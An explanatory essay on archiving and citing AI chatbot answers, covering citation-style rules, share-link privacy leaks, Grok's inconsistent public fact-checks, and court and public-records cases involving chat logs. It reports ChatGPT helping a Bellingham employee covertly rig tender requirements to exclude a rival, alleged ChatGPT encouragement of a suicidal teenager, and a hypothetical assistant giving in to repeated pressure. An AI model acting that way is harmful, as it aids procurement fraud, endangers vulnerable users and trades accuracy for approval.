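To cite the answer, Anna needs a saved copy of the reply itself, even if every link in it is perfect. An assistant often combines several pages, leaves out parts of each and draws a conclusion that none of them states. That conclusion could be wrong even if every source were accurate, and a reader who had only the sources couldn't tell who had made the mistake. To judge the answer fairly, a later reader needs both the reply and the linked pages as they were on the day she asked.

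### The Internet Archive's Ask Me Twice project

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, has started to keep copies of chatbot answers. Its Wayback Machine saves dated copies of web pages, and a project called Ask Me Twice applies the same idea to assistants. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* states the project's purpose as a question: "What did the AIs say and when did they say it?"

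Graham (2026), in *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)*, describes a project that sends questions to many chatbots around the world on a schedule and records the prompts and replies with the Wayback Machine. Some sessions last several turns and include follow-up questions. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, wants journalists, researchers and policymakers to use the collection. In July 2026 he described it as a work in progress and asked for help.

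The best indication of the size of the Internet Archive's effort to record chatbot answers is a November 2025 CNN report that appears to describe it. According to Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content (Including Google's AI Overviews)* (2025), which quoted the report, the Archive's staff were writing hundreds of questions a day based on the news and recording the replies. One Slashdot reader objected that an archive should preserve people's work and not a machine's imitation of it. But historians keep old newspapers partly for their mistakes, which show what people were reading at the time, and chatbot answers now have some of the same value.

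Changes in a chatbot's answers are much harder to archive than changes to a web page. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds 879 copies of a page about vaccine safety from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Only four versions are distinct, so anyone can see that the text changed three times and roughly when. If the Archive asked a chatbot about vaccine safety 879 times, it might get 879 different texts. Saving one reply a month would be misleading, because two lists collected from a chatbot minutes apart start with a different item about a third of the time. The Archive would need several replies from each date to show that a chatbot's position had changed.

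Anna also can't learn from the collection what her own assistant told her. The Archive's questions don't include her history, and its staff may never have asked about her medicines. The project can provide a dated, independent sample of an assistant's answers, which would be useful if a company later denied that its product had ever given a certain kind of answer.

The sources behind the answers are becoming harder to archive. Many publishers now block the crawler that collects pages for the Wayback Machine, because they fear AI companies will train models on the stored copies. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive* (Lozo, 2026) reports that 241 sites block the crawler, including 23 news organizations. Reddit blocks it too. The Guardian lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's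 Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

The Archive can still save a chatbot's reply, but because of the blocks it may have no copy of the article the reply linked to. If the publisher later edits or deletes that article, nobody outside can establish whether the assistant misquoted it. Publishers have a real grievance about unpaid use of their work. They can keep their own archives, but these are weaker evidence in a dispute over their own edits. Graham argues that blocking libraries makes history easier to rewrite. He also says the Archive limits bulk downloading, and in April 2026 he was reportedly in talks to regain access.

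Archiving can also compromise users' privacy. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 conversations with these and other chatbots on the Internet Archive. The users had turned on a sharing setting, but some may not have realized that strangers could find their conversations. Ask Me Twice avoids this problem because the Archive writes its own questions.

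### Grok and the effect of answering in public

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where it gives many of its answers publicly. Anyone can tag it under a post and ask "is this true?", and its reply appears in the thread. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar Perplexity account between February and September 2025.

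Public replies let outsiders find contradictions that would stay hidden in private chats. In June 2025, during the Israel-Iran war, somebody posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and claimed it was real. Users repeatedly asked Grok about it, and researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected its 312 replies. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok switching between confirming and denying the damage, sometimes within the same minute. Grok variously placed the airport in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Gaza and Tehran.

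At first, 34% of the replies treated the damage as real. If all the others denied it, two users picked at random would have got opposite verdicts about 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). Then a Community Note, a correction written and approved by X users, appeared under the video. Grok began citing it within about a minute and became more accurate, although a few replies still called the footage real. The video had been fake all along, but most of the later replies were right to change with the new evidence. Grok was steadier on another rumour, about an Iranian general. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it couldn't verify the claim.

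Renault and colleagues compared the two bots' verdicts with each other and with those of professional fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives figures from a later version of the study that covered more posts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity, on posts that both rated | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers, 100 posts | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers, 100 posts | 57.7% |
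| Human fact-checkers with each other, 100 posts | 64.0% |
| Grok 3 and human fact-checkers, 188 posts | 57.9% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other, 188 posts | 59.3% |

The bots' low figures look less alarming beside those of human fact-checkers, who often disagree about borderline posts, so no bot could match all of them at once. One bot called a post true and the other called it false in 13.6% of cases, so most of their disagreements were milder. In the first sample, the public Grok bot agreed with the professionals significantly less than they agreed with each other, but the versions of Grok that developers can use directly did not. In the larger sample, Grok 3 agreed with the professionals almost as much as they agreed with each other.

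Wack and Warren found closer agreement in a newer set of requests, from January and February 2026. They asked one of Perplexity's models to judge 600 posts that Grok had already assessed. It agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures leave out posts that the Perplexity model couldn't resolve, which were presumably among the hardest. Two models can also make the same mistake, as happened in the tests on court cases.

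Most of Grok's verdicts would be hard to check. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts that people had asked about had been deleted or made private, which makes a reply like "yes, this is true" of little use because readers can't see what it refers to.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, found that few people besides the asker usually saw Grok's public replies, and that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once. Human correction was also rare. In Wack and Warren's data, 84.4% of the posts that people questioned had no Community Note, and only 3.3% displayed one. Competition from Grok may also have reduced note-writing. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a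 study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which participation in Community Notes fell below its expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch.

Researchers can still use replies that almost nobody read at the time. Indicator's public tracker lists the posts with the most requests for a Grok fact-check and shows Grok's typical verdict on each. A user who got an odd answer can compare it with the answers other users got, which Anna can't do with her painkiller advice. But if an assistant answered only in public, people wouldn't ask it many of their private questions, including some for which they most need reliable answers.

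## How citation rules have handled AI answers

Many students, scholars and lawyers now cite AI answers, which brings private answers into public. The main style guides' editors have had to decide what such a citation should contain, and their decisions are a practical test of whether an AI answer can work as a shared reference point. A citation is useful only if other people can find the same text. In 2023 the editors mostly thought this was impossible for AI answers. By the end of 2025 they had largely changed their minds, although chatbots still gave different replies to the same question.

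### From unrecoverable output to a citable chat

The American Psychological Association (APA) publishes a citation style that psychologists and many other social scientists use. In *How to cite ChatGPT*, a post for the APA's style blog, McAdoo (2023) explained that other readers could not retrieve a chat. APA authors usually cite unretrievable material, such as a phone call, as a personal communication, but ChatGPT's replies did not come from a person. McAdoo therefore advised authors to credit OpenAI and cite the software as a whole, with the date of its version. They could put long replies in an appendix, which mattered because ChatGPT would answer the same prompt differently in the next chat. JCU Library recorded APA's interim advice from the following week, which described ChatGPT's output as "not recoverable", meaning that a reader couldn't find it from the reference.

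A reference of this kind identified the tool but not the answer. A reader who followed it would reach ChatGPT's front page and could only ask the question again. The answer the author had read appeared only in the appendix.

In May 2023 OpenAI introduced share links, web addresses that open a copy of a conversation. APA did not let authors cite a specific chat until 9 September 2025, according to VSE Library's *Update to GenAI citation rules according to APA*. Models were still not repeatable, but APA accepted a copy of the chat that other people could open. An answer has to be fixed to be citable, but the assistant doesn't have to be able to produce it again.

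### What a reference lets a reader check

Swinburne's *Generative AI Tools* (2026) sets out APA's current template. If Anna had made a share link for her Monday chat, her reference might look like this, with the link itself at the end:

> Anthropic. (2026, November 30). *Taking ibuprofen with paracetamol* [Generative AI chat]. Claude Opus 5.5. Link to the shared chat

| Element | What a reader can check |
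|---|---|
| Anthropic | Which company runs the assistant |
| 2026, November 30 | Whether the answer came before or after a change in medical advice |
| *Taking ibuprofen with paracetamol* | Very little, because users can rename their chats |
| [Generative AI chat] | That a machine wrote the replies |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Which model to test, if the company still offers it |
| Link to the shared chat | The exact words of the question and the answer |

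APA advises authors to leave the prompt out of the reference and keep it in their own records, according to Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide*, so readers need the link to see the conversation. If Anna's link stopped working, Ben would know the topic, the day and the company, but not what she had asked or what she had read. The model's name is also optional, so she could have written just "Claude", and Ben wouldn't know which model she had used.

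For tools without share links, SAE Library's *How do I reference an AI chat or other AI-generated content* recommends the older method of citing the tool and putting the transcript in an appendix. The appendix lasts as long as the paper, but readers have to trust that the author copied the chat accurately.

### Four ways to name the author

The Modern Language Association (MLA), whose style is common in literary studies, made a similar change. In an early version of its advice, which University of Valley Forge's *MLA Format Style Guide* reproduces, the MLA noted that ChatGPT couldn't create a link to a conversation and suggested a browser extension that could. In the August 2025 version, which appears in St. Charles Community College's *Citation Guides*, the MLA prefers a stable link to the conversation and accepts a general link to the tool if no stable link is available. It also asks writers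 to name the model as specifically as possible.

In 2023 The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* compared a chat to an email or a phone call. Each conversation had its own address, but only its owner could log in and open it, so the editors kept chats out of bibliographies. The Chicago Manual of Style now suggests a footnote with the address from ChatGPT's share button, though for most writing it is enough to name the tool in the text. Chats still don't usually belong in a Chicago bibliography, and an author who lists one should include a public link, according to McMaster University's *How Do I Cite Generative AI?*

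American lawyers mostly use the Bluebook, which student editors at four law reviews produce. Its 22nd edition, published in May 2025, introduced a rule for citing AI output. The rule relies on a stored file instead of a link.

| Style | Whose name takes the author's place | Where the prompt appears | How a reader can see the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA | The company | In the linked chat | Share link |
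| MLA | Nobody's | In the title, quoted or described | Share link, if the tool has one |
| Chicago | The tool in a note, the company in a bibliography | In the text or the note | Share link |
| Bluebook | The person who wrote the prompt | In the citation, word for word | PDF on file |

The four styles disagree about whom to list as the author because they disagree about who is responsible for the words. The Bluebook names the user who entered the prompt. That user didn't write the answer but can vouch for the record of it. MLA lists no author because its editors don't regard a tool as one. APA's choice of the company fits best with the view that companies should answer for what their assistants tell people, but McAdoo's reason for it was narrower. He credited OpenAI as the author of the algorithm, which isn't the same as holding it responsible for the algorithm's claims.

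### The Bluebook's saved PDF

Rule 18.3 of the Bluebook requires an author to save a screenshot of the AI's output as a PDF and keep it on file. The Writing Center at Georgetown Law's *Bluebook Rule 18* (2026) says the citation must include who wrote the prompt, the model, the exact prompt, the date and where the PDF is stored. In one of the Bluebook's examples, Luke Cronin asks Google's Gemini whether Beyoncé or Taylor Swift would make a better Supreme Court justice, and the *Columbia Law Review* keeps the PDF.

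Readers have to ask the journal for the PDF, which is slower than opening a link, but neither Cronin nor Google can delete it. The Bluebook similarly requires authors to save ordinary web pages as a PDF or through an archiving service such as Perma.cc. An author could still alter the screenshot before making the PDF. Adding a share link would let readers compare the PDF with the company's copy, and the PDF would still be available if the link stopped working.

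Lawyers have criticized the rule heavily. Jessica Gunder, who teaches law at the University of Idaho, objects first in *Yikes! The Bluebook's Generative AI Rule Is Flawed* (2026) that it covers how to cite AI output but not when. She thinks writers should cite and preserve output that they rely on as evidence or authority. Her example is an AI tool's pizza recipe that used glue to keep the cheese on. A writer who ridicules the recipe should be able to show it. But she sees no reason to cite a tool that helped with research or drafting, just as a judge doesn't cite the clerk who wrote the first draft of an order.

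Her objection about the burden on authors is only partly convincing. She cites research in which more than 85% of lawyers and their staff could convert a document to PDF, but fewer than 5% could do so while keeping links active and turning headings into bookmarks. Rule 18.3 doesn't require links or bookmarks, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Capturing a conversation that runs over many screens is harder than converting it to PDF.

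Long conversations are harder to cite. A lawyer replying to a motion might upload the motion and some sample replies, ask for several rounds of changes, and finish by telling the assistant to capitalize "Court". Quoting only that last instruction would be useless, and quoting everything would fill pages. The Bluebook's editors seem to have had short questions in mind, and one of their examples leaves out the prompt. The education writer Stephen Downes suggests a short paraphrase instead, which MLA allows. That seems better, as long as the saved copy contains the whole exchange.

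Gunder's most serious objection concerns confidentiality. A lawyer may have told the assistant how a client described their pain, or that the lawyer doubted a witness. If a court read Rule 18.3 as covering drafting, lawyers would have to reveal their clients' information and their own strategy. The risk is real because Florida's appellate courts require citations in the latest Bluebook form, and some judges already demand that lawyers disclose their use of AI. Gunder wants people to read the rule as covering only output that the lawyer chooses to rely on, which would remove the risk.

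Gunder also argues that a citation can't help readers find AI output, because the same prompt won't produce it again. But an answer can be preserved even if it can't be repeated. Readers don't need to regenerate Cronin's answer, because the *Columbia Law Review* has it on file. Gunder's source for her claim about prompts is an article whose author asked ChatGPT-3.5 whether it always gives identical responses to identical prompts, and cited the chat. The claim is true, but the citation gives only the question and the date, so readers can't see the reply that supported it.

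### Evidence of what the assistant wrote, or authority for a claim

Gunder's distinction groups evidence with authority, but an answer cited as authority also has to be correct. Anna can cite an accurate copy of her chat to show Ben what the assistant told her, even if the advice was wrong. If she cites it to prove that the two painkillers are safe together, the advice has to be right too, and the NHS page would be a much better source.

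In an article that LawSites quotes, Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, argues that lawyers should almost never cite AI and should instead cite the verified sources it helped them find. In the rare cases where the output itself matters, she would add a label such as "not cited for accuracy of content". Jayne Woods of the University of Missouri goes further and doesn't regard chatbots as authorities even about themselves.

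Librarians have made the broadest case against citing chatbots as information sources. Nogueira and Rein start from publishers' refusal to accept chatbots as authors. A reader who sees a claim with Darwin's name and a page number knows who made it and where. A citation to "OpenAI" implies that OpenAI made the claim, and Nogueira and Rein reject that implication. They accept citations to organizations such as the United Nations, because the people in an organization can take responsibility for a report.

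They also worry that a citation can make a chatbot's guess look like established knowledge. Other writers may then repeat the guess, and developers may train the next models on it. A citation rule might encourage students to copy a chatbot's text as long as they add a reference. The rule would also be nearly impossible to enforce, since software can't reliably detect AI text. They would prefer authors to disclose how they used a chatbot, and perhaps to mark any sentences copied from it verbatim.

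McAdoo's experience supports part of this case. He asked ChatGPT for sources to back up its claims about the brain, and it gave him five. He found four, but the fifth seemed not to exist, and its identifier belonged to a different article. He concluded that authors may do better to read and cite the original sources.

The argument for citing AI answers is that readers still need to see what the author relied on. APA's stated reason for citing AI, quoted by Augusta University, is that readers should be able to "understand, evaluate, and potentially replicate" the work. A line such as "the author used ChatGPT to summarize the evidence" meets Nogueira and Rein's demand for disclosure, but a reader who suspects a mistake in the summary has nothing to examine. Sometimes there is also no original source to cite in place of the AI answer.

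The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nogueira and Rein object to treating a chatbot as the source of a fact, but a scholar could avoid that by disclosing the tool and citing the original articles for every factual claim. The scholar could still attach the chat so that readers can see how it shaped the work. Nogueira and Rein's 2024 complaint that nobody can trace a chatbot's output is also weaker now that three of the four styles ask for a link to it, though a link doesn't show that the output is true.

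### What a share link shows and who can delete it

OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a share link from a personal ChatGPT account opens a snapshot of the conversation. Later messages don't appear unless the owner updates the link. If a reader replies, ChatGPT makes a private copy for that reader and doesn't change the shared version. The snapshot is close to a fixed text, although the owner can change how much of the conversation it covers.

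Links from workplace and university accounts are less dependable. Only members of the same organization can open them, so Anna's employer might have a good record that Ben can't see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*, from August 2026, says these links don't pick up later messages automatically, but the company's December page warns that they can. An author who shared a chat from work in the summer might wonder whether the link still shows what they cited.

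Share links can also leave out context behind an answer. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to all their chats, such as "keep answers short and skip the warnings". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people who open a shared link don't see these instructions. A reader could therefore blame the assistant for leaving out a warning that the user had told it to skip. Some ChatGPT Enterprise links show a conversation about an uploaded file but not the file.

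Users can also share a single reply without the rest of the conversation. This protects their privacy, but it can hide how they got the reply. Suppose the assistant first told Anna to ask a pharmacist, then gave in and approved the combination after she objected three times. A link to the last reply would show the approval without the objections.

The person who created a shared ChatGPT link can delete it at any time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* states that deleting the conversation also removes the link, and that deleting the account removes all of that person's shared conversations. Anyone who then follows the reference gets a "404 Not Found" error, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*. Readers who saved the chat to their own accounts keep their copies, but nobody else knows who those readers are.

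Authors can therefore destroy their own evidence, sometimes by accident. Cal State LA's *AI Literacy and Ethics*, a library guide, calls these addresses "permanent links" but warns students that deleting the chat will break the link. It adds that Perplexity links made without an account expire after 14 days, possibly before a teacher has marked the essay. A scholar criticized over a cited chat could also delete it on purpose. A writer can't withdraw a printed book this way, because libraries and readers own the copies.

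### Shared chats in search engines

A citation needs a link that anyone can open, but such a link can also expose people who meant to share a chat with one friend. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations. Users had ticked a box that made these chats discoverable, but some may have thought they were only creating a link to send. OpenAI removed the option within days of press coverage. Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described it as a "short-lived experiment" that had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

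Grok's users had even less warning. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok chats, compared with over 4,500 from ChatGPT. Pressing "share" published the chat on Grok's website, with no notice that strangers might find it. The Grok chats included medical questions, business details and at least one password. Removing such pages from a search engine doesn't remove every copy. Zuhair, in *ChatGPT Conversations Are Still Accessible Through a 'Shady Technique'*, reported that some chats were still in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine after OpenAI began its clean-up, and that the Wayback Machine's director said OpenAI had not asked for their removal.

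It happened again in July 2026, when at least 200 shared Claude conversations appeared in Google, some with CVs and health details (TechSpot, *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*). Anthropic replied that it had given search engines no list of the chats, and suggested that users had posted the links publicly (Horne, 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*). Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, found that Google missed the pages' instruction not to list them in search results because another setting stopped it from reading the pages. Google can list an address that it finds on another site even if it can't read the page.

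Users would be safer if services separated sending a chat to a friend from publishing it for citation, which share buttons now combine. Sending a chat could create a link that only the friend can open. Before publishing one, users could see exactly what strangers will see and black out private details. The published page would need to mark each gap so that readers know something is missing.

Public links can mislead readers as well as expose users. Nolan describes marketers discussing whether to script Grok conversations that mention their products, because each shared chat becomes a web page on Grok's site. Such a page would accurately record what Grok wrote, but it would provide little evidence of how Grok responds to people who haven't steered it.

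### Dead links and changing pages

Ordinary web links also stop working, as share links do. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages it sampled from 2013 were gone ten years later, as were about a quarter of all the pages it sampled from 2013 to 2023. On Wikipedia, 54% of articles had at least one dead link among their references. These figures don't include pages whose text changed while the address stayed the same, which a reader may not notice.

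In a blog post criticizing Rule 18.3, Woods complained that saving and converting screenshots takes too long. Typepad, which hosted the blog, later closed, and LawSites reported that her post was no longer accessible. Readers can still find a copy because someone followed the Bluebook's archiving rule for web pages and saved it in Perma.cc, and Gunder's footnotes include the address.

Share links are unlikely to last longer than ordinary web links. Like web pages, they depend on a company's survival, but they also depend on the user never clearing their history. Researchers could measure the difference by collecting the share links in published papers and testing them every year.

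### How reference works combine revision with citation

Reference works on the web solved much of this problem long before chatbots. Every edit to a Wikipedia article creates a new version with its own permanent link. An author can cite the version they read while other people go on improving the article, and a reader can compare that version with the current one and see who changed what. A link to an old version normally shows the main text that the author saw, although administrators can delete old versions, and an old version may load the current copy of an image or an information box.

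The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* instead archives its whole collection as an edition four times a year, while experts continue to revise their entries as the field changes. The citation it suggests for each entry points to an archived edition, such as Winter 2025, rather than the live page. Readers don't have to sort through hundreds of small edits, but the archive doesn't include a sentence that an author added and removed between two editions.

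Both works show that a text can change and still be citable. They also lead readers from the old text to the new one, which a citation alone can't do. The Bluebook's rule for revised web pages is less helpful. It requires authors to replace the original date with the date of the update, without marking it as an update, so readers can't tell from the citation that an earlier version existed.

An assistant's answer has no later version to link to, so someone has to attach any correction to the saved copy.

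### What a citable AI answer would need

The weaknesses of these citation rules and the strengths of the reference works suggest what a service should save when a user asks for a citable answer.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact text | Readers have to trust somebody's summary |
| Prompt and earlier turns | Nobody can see that the user pressed for the answer or had mentioned a medicine |
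| Model version | Nobody can tell whether a known fault affected the answer |
| Date and time | An answer from before a safety warning looks like one that ignored it |
| Sources, as they were that day | Nobody can tell whether the assistant misread a page or the page has changed |
| Identifier | Two people can't be sure they are discussing the same answer |
| Notice of later correction | A wrong answer goes on looking as good as a right one |

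A good share link already provides the text, the prompt and a kind of identifier, and the citation adds a date and sometimes a model name. Links to sources lead only to the live pages. None of the four styles calls for a correction notice.

The identifier for a saved AI answer should not depend on the user's account. Scholarly journals give each article a permanent code that redirects readers to its current location, and an AI company could do the same for saved answers. If a user withdrew an answer for privacy reasons, the code could lead to a short notice that it had existed, with its date and model. A copy held by a library or an independent archive would protect the record if the company closed.

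Some of what shaped the answer, including the user's memories and the operator's hidden instructions, is too private or commercially sensitive to publish. The operator can keep these in its own log. The public page could still state that custom instructions or memories were active, so readers would know that someone else might have received different advice.

The notice of correction takes the most work because somebody has to find the faulty answers. A company could search its records for them and add a dated warning to each saved page, leaving the original words visible underneath, much as journals do with retracted articles. The company would miss some faulty answers, especially those with unusual wording, and readers might assume that a page without a warning had been approved. Each saved page should therefore show whether anyone has checked the answer, and nearly all of them would have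 to be marked unchecked.

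## Courts, regulators and public bodies: AI conversations as records

A correction on a saved answer helps later readers but comes too late for anyone who has already acted on the advice. If that person complains, someone has to establish what the assistant wrote. Courts and public bodies have done this using records that range from one screenshot to thousands of pages of chats.

### An airline's chatbot

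Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare by sending in a form within 90 days. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

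In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot wrote, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another.

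Moffatt's main evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An Air Canada employee had already admitted by email that the reply contained "misleading words", so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the image was genuine. The tribunal can also accept evidence that an ordinary court would not. If an operator denied that its assistant had written the words, a screenshot alone might not be enough.

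The screenshot also couldn't show why the chatbot gave this advice. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether it was a language model or a simpler program that picked from prepared replies. The decision also doesn't establish how many other passengers read the same advice. Moffatt could win without this information, but a regulator who wanted to compensate everyone affected would need it.

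Moffatt's only evidence for the size of the reduced fare was a phone call in which an Air Canada employee had quoted about $380 per flight. The airline was in the best position to show the real fare but provided no evidence of it, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A company that kept no chat logs might also have the missing evidence counted against it, though it would have a better excuse if it had deleted the logs under a published privacy policy.

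### Lawsuits over harm to users

Chat logs are the main evidence in several lawsuits over far more serious harm. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint quotes from months of ChatGPT conversations they found on his phone. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November, OpenAI replied that the quotations were selective and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

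Both sides may be quoting accurately, because a months-long conversation can contain both kinds of message. The full log can show what the chatbot wrote, how often, and what Adam had told it beforehand, but not what he would have done without the chatbot, which the two sides also dispute.

The Raines could read the chats because they had their son's phone. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The son had posted videos of some of his chats online, but according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give the estate the full history.

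A court can order a company to hand over such records during *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. But a family may need to see the chats before it can tell whether it has a case. The estate represents the victim, not her son, who wrote the messages. It has a strong claim to see his messages about her and a weaker claim to see the rest.

### A judge who asked thirty times

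In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. All three judges agreed that earlier decisions required them to apply the increase, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately that those decisions were wrong. He had asked AI models what "physically restrained" ordinarily means, since no dictionary he knew of defined the phrase.

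Newsom asked Claude the same question twice and was unsettled to get slightly different answers, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat every time. The wording, length and examples varied, but he found that every reply required tangible force, applied by a person's body or by an object such as handcuffs. He came to see the variation as a strength, because people in the street would also have worded their answers differently, and he thinks the ordinary meaning is whatever their answers have in common.

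His method is a good example of how to report AI answers. An appendix gives the full replies with the question and the date, 9 August 2024, and footnotes name the model versions, so readers can dispute his summary. For example, Claude's first reply in the appendix lists blocking someone's path, which requires neither contact nor an instrument, as a form of restraint. That matters because another appeals court had applied the increase to robbers who pointed guns at their victims and blocked one victim's path.

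The record shows what three free chatbots wrote on one day, not how Americans use the phrase. Thirty replies from three models are much weaker evidence than replies from thirty people, because each model drew on the same training every time. Ten runs per model can easily miss a rare answer. Newsom asked only for a definition. The replies would probably have been less stable if he had asked who should win the case, because models often give contradictory answers to that kind of question.

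### A minister's ChatGPT history

In January 2025 somebody asked the British government for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused on grounds of cost in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Kyle's account mixed private and official chats, and only the official ones fell under the Freedom of Information Act. The department estimated that separating them in the exported data file would cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It suggested asking for a plain text copy of the official chats instead.

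The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter to people without a scientific background. He also asked what digital inclusion means, then asked for its definition. Both answers mention affordable internet access, suitable devices, skills and support, but only the first mentions designing websites and apps for people with disabilities.

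The release doesn't name the model or give dates, so readers can't tell whether Kyle asked those two questions a minute or a month apart. It also doesn't show what he did with the answers. He may have based a policy on ChatGPT's ten reasons for slow adoption, or glanced at them before a meeting with people who knew more. To find out, a reader would need to compare the chats with his speeches, emails and decisions.

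### City officials' chats

Reporters in Washington State asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages, according to *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025). They compared the logs with published documents and found that about half the sentences in a letter from the mayor of Bellingham matched ChatGPT's text fully or in part. None of the documents they reviewed disclosed the use of AI.

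The logs also showed staff catching mistakes. In the city of Everett, ChatGPT summarized 29 public comments on a planning document as expressing concern about the pace of development. A staff member replied that the comments seemed to support more housing, and ChatGPT offered to revise its analysis. This exchange is good evidence that somebody was checking, but someone who had only the final document would not know about it.

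KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that a Bellingham employee preparing a public tender for billing software asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour one company, VertexOne. The employee then asked it to tailor a requirement to exclude a rival, Origin SmartCity, "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT complied, and the city included that requirement word for word. At least 16 of the tender's 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's text exactly. VertexOne won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million with a bid about $1 million higher than Origin's.

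A lawyer who specializes in procurement fraud told KNKX that whistleblowers usually expose such cases, because biased requirements tend to look like technical detail. Here the employee had typed the intention into a chat that the city later had to release. The log is strong evidence of what the employee wanted, but much weaker evidence that the requirement changed the result. Staff had already preferred VertexOne after seeing both products, and Origin still came second out of 13 applicants, so the requirement didn't completely exclude it. The log also doesn't show a motive, and the reporters found no sign that the employee stood to gain. The city opened an independent investigation after the reporters asked for comment.

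The released records included no chats from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, although she said she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work. She hadn't logged in, so the services hadn't saved them. She told Sanford that the work was "transitory", which nobody can check without the chats, and that she now makes sure she is logged in.

### When a chat is a public record

Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) tells agencies that both the prompt and the reply are public records if they concern public business, even if the employee used a personal account. The Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) adds that the retention period depends on a record's content and purpose, not its format. A chat that shaped a contract should therefore be kept longer than one that fixed a spreadsheet.

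Britain's information regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view. Its May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, says that prompts and replies fall under FOI law when staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps past conversations, the public body must search them when a request covers them. Inaccuracy doesn't exempt an answer from release, though the body should explain any doubts about it. The regulator also tells staff to move official chats into the organization's filing system. If Kyle had done that, the department wouldn't have needed to separate his official chats from his private ones.

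The US federal government has adopted a narrower rule. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) says that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on whether the agency relied on it, circulated it or saved it in its own systems. A chat that merely remains on a company's servers isn't necessarily a record. Agencies may destroy some drafts that do count as records as soon as the next version exists.

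This rule spares agencies from storing every idle question, but it could have hidden something like the Bellingham tender. The finished requirements would clearly be a record, but a federal employee might never save the prompt asking to exclude a rival, and might reasonably read NARA's guidance as not requiring it. The public would most need to see that prompt. Agencies could close this gap by keeping the full chat whenever AI text goes into a contract or decision.

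Public bodies may need extra software to keep AI conversations as records. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* warns that AI systems are not designed to keep records and generally lack the necessary functions.

### How an audit trail reveals tampering

An operator's audit trail needs everything a citable answer contains, plus the hidden instructions, any stored memories and any safety filter that changed the reply. Each entry also needs a time and an account code. The log should also record who has read or exported it, since the people who maintain it can misuse it.

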